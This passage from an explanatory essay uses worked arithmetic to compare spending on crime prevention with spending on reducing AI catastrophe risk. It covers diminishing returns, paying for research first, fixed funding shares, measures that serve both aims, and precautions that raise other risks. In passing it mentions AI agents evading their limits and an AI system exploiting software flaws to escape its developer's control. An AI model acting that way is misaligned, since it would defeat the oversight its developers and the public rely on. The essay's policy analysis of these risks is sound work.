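| 6% | 80% | $6.0 billion | $6.7 billion |
| 20% | 98% | $20.0 billion | $20.2 billion |

The programmes now get equal shares at break-even, and small errors in *p* no longer move the whole budget from one to the other. Splitting helps most when the programmes are about equally good. Some projects, however, do little good until they are fully funded. Half the money for a tsunami warning system may buy sensors but no way to alert anyone on the coast, so the official should pay for the whole system or none of it.

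Diminishing returns also limit how much is worth spending in total. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, a company should never spend more on information security than about 37% of the loss it expects without that spending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this limit to controls on AI agents. If the limit also held for the catastrophe, spending $1 billion would exceed it only when *p* was below about 0.03%. At a *p* of 1%, B would be far within the limit but still a worse use of the money than A, so the limit can be used to identify gross overspending but not to choose between two programmes.

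Very large programmes affect one another because each reduces the income left to pay for the others. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that a society facing several catastrophes should not necessarily prevent them all, even if preventing each one alone would pass a cost-benefit test. If five programmes each took 15% of people's remaining income, people would be left with 44% of what they started with, and giving up the next dollar would hurt much more than giving up the first. As City AM's *Avoiding armageddon* explains, the ordinary cost-benefit test still works for a few projects that are small relative to the economy. It works for a $1 billion budget, but not for several programmes as large as the 15.8% of output in Jones's baseline.

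### Paying for information first

Before funding either programme, the official could spend part of the budget on research. The official in the earlier example thinks there is an 80% chance that *p* is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 20%. Without research, the best choice is B, worth $4.1 billion on average. An official who knew *p* would choose A if it were 0.1% and B if it were 20%, for an average of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 20 = $6.4 billion. If learning *p* cost $100 million and benefits were proportional to the money left, the remaining $900 million would produce benefits worth about $5.8 billion on average.

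Real research is less reliable. If a $100 million study gave the right answer only 80% of the time, the average would be about $4.7 billion, still more than $4.1 billion. The gain would disappear if the study were little better than a guess, or if the danger grew while the official waited for the results.

The official only needs to know whether B is worth more than $3 billion, so the research doesn't have to measure *p* precisely. Testing how well B works can answer that question just as well as studying *p*, and may cost less. If the tests showed that B cut the chance of catastrophe by only 0.1% of its value, A would be the better choice across the whole range of *p*.

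Government institutes already study different risks. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), South Korea's AI safety institute works on loss of control, while its American counterpart concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible on present evidence, but it recommends further research because better measurement makes both overreaction and inaction less likely. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, since a cheap study can be worth paying for even when a low estimate of *p* is a good reason not to fund B yet.

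### A fixed share for each risk

Some funders avoid comparing every grant by giving each kind of work its own share of the money. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, explains why it does this in *Worldview Diversification*. It divides its money among four "worldviews", or sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. One favours measurable improvements in health and income, and another favours preventing global catastrophes. When it was called Open Philanthropy, it described these shares as "buckets" of capital.

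The foundation mainly argues that some values have no common scale. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about how to compare a life saved today with a better chance of survival for future generations. It adds that each area has a limited number of excellent projects, and that keeping several programmes running lets a funder expand whichever one new evidence favours. It concedes that if one worldview were clearly better than the others, all the money should go to that worldview's causes. A donor can also take larger risks than an investor, because a failed grant does not bankrupt anyone.

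Dividing the budget into shares also protects against errors in *p*. With the square-root returns above, an even split achieves at least 71% of the best possible benefit, whatever *p* is. Putting everything into A when *p* is 20% would achieve only 15% of that best possible benefit. A reserved share might also protect work on disasters that have no present victims to lobby for it.

The first argument against fixed shares is that they can be wasteful. *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* shows that giving each area the same amount every year can leave both worse off. In this example, two offices have equal budgets, and the table shows the effect of the last $100 million each spends.

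| | Crime prevented | Cut in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $200 million | 0.2% of its value |
| Year 2 | $500 million | 0.05% of its value |

Suppose the crime office lends $100 million to the catastrophe office in the first year and gets it back in the second. If returns stay the same for the extra money, then over the two years the crime office prevents $300 million more crime, and the catastrophe office cuts the chance of catastrophe by another 0.15% of its original level. Both offices do better without anyone having to decide how much crime is worth how much safety.

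A reader who replied to the essay pointed out that an office could get much the same gain by saving money from poor years for good ones. The reader also warned that if the catastrophe office became more alarmed every year, it might keep borrowing and promise to repay when it was less worried. The shares exist partly to protect other work in case that office is wrong, and the loans would remove that protection. One remedy is to require the office to state in advance what evidence would make it more or less alarmed.

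The essay favours having funders estimate the value of work in different areas on one scale, but describes such estimates as still very rudimentary for speculative, long-term risks. Until they improve, shares are a reasonable way to divide a large budget, provided that offices can save and lend money and somebody reviews the shares on a set date. Shares are harder to justify for a small budget, which may not be enough to fund two programmes properly.

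### Measures that serve both aims

Separate offices can also overlook measures that help with both problems. Suppose programme C costs $1 billion, prevents $2 billion of crime and cuts the chance of catastrophe by 0.5% of its value. The crime office would reject C because A prevents more crime, and the catastrophe office would reject it because B cuts the chance of catastrophe by more. But if *p* is 3%, C is worth $2 billion + $1.5 billion = $3.5 billion, more than either A or B. C is the best of the three whenever *p* is between 2% and 4%.

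A disease surveillance network built for ordinary outbreaks can also detect a new one, but governments need to arrange permission for that use in advance. Researchers in Seattle had been collecting nasal swabs to study how ordinary flu spreads. In late February 2020 they tested some for the new coronavirus and found it in a teenager who had not travelled recently, an early sign that Covid-19 was spreading locally. Officials soon told them to stop, partly because the laboratory was not certified to diagnose patients.

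Repairing software should have a similar double benefit, since the same flaw could let in a thief or an AI system trying to escape its developer's control. Saeri and colleagues make a related argument about safeguards built into AI models. One model can help people carry out cyberattacks, spread disinformation and develop weapons, so securing it against theft or filtering its answers could reduce several risks at once.

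Incident reports improve the estimates for both problems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that an organisation that cannot reconstruct what its AI agents did cannot know what its controls are worth. Fraud reports show how much money A saves, and reports of agents evading their limits show how often B's safeguards fail, though not how likely a catastrophe is.

If a measure reduces both present harms and catastrophic risk, an official should count both benefits but the cost only once, and should check that the second benefit is real. Supporters of any programme have a reason to claim that it also prevents catastrophes, because even a tiny cut in the chance of a $10 trillion loss looks valuable.

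### When reducing one risk raises another

Airport security is a precaution that creates a different danger, and that danger has been measured. Mueller and Stewart cite an estimate that longer queues and higher costs at US airports led some people to drive instead of fly, causing 500 or more extra road deaths a year. They value that loss at $3.2 billion a year. Any assessment of the security measures should subtract this amount from their benefits.

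For AI, the most disputed case is restricting who may use the best models, which might stop some attacks but might also concentrate power. Barak's essay for Windows on Theory compares a pause in AI development, which might entrench the leading companies, to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises only the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear powers.

Suppose programme B is such a restriction, and it raises the chance of a permanent seizure of power by 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000. If that outcome would also cost $10 trillion, the side effect costs $2 billion. B is then better than A only if *p* × $100 billion − $2 billion is more than $3 billion, so the break-even probability rises from 3% to 5%.

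Nobody has measured how much a restriction would raise the risk of concentrated power, but the Delphi panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation by 2030 was 18%, close to its 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. The 18% also covers unfair distribution of AI's benefits, so it is not an estimate of the chance that someone will seize a government.

The official may be able to change the restriction instead of rejecting it. Barak wants the press and the bodies that oversee governments to have access to strong AI models. If giving them access halved the side effect without helping attackers, the break-even probability would fall from 5% to 4%.
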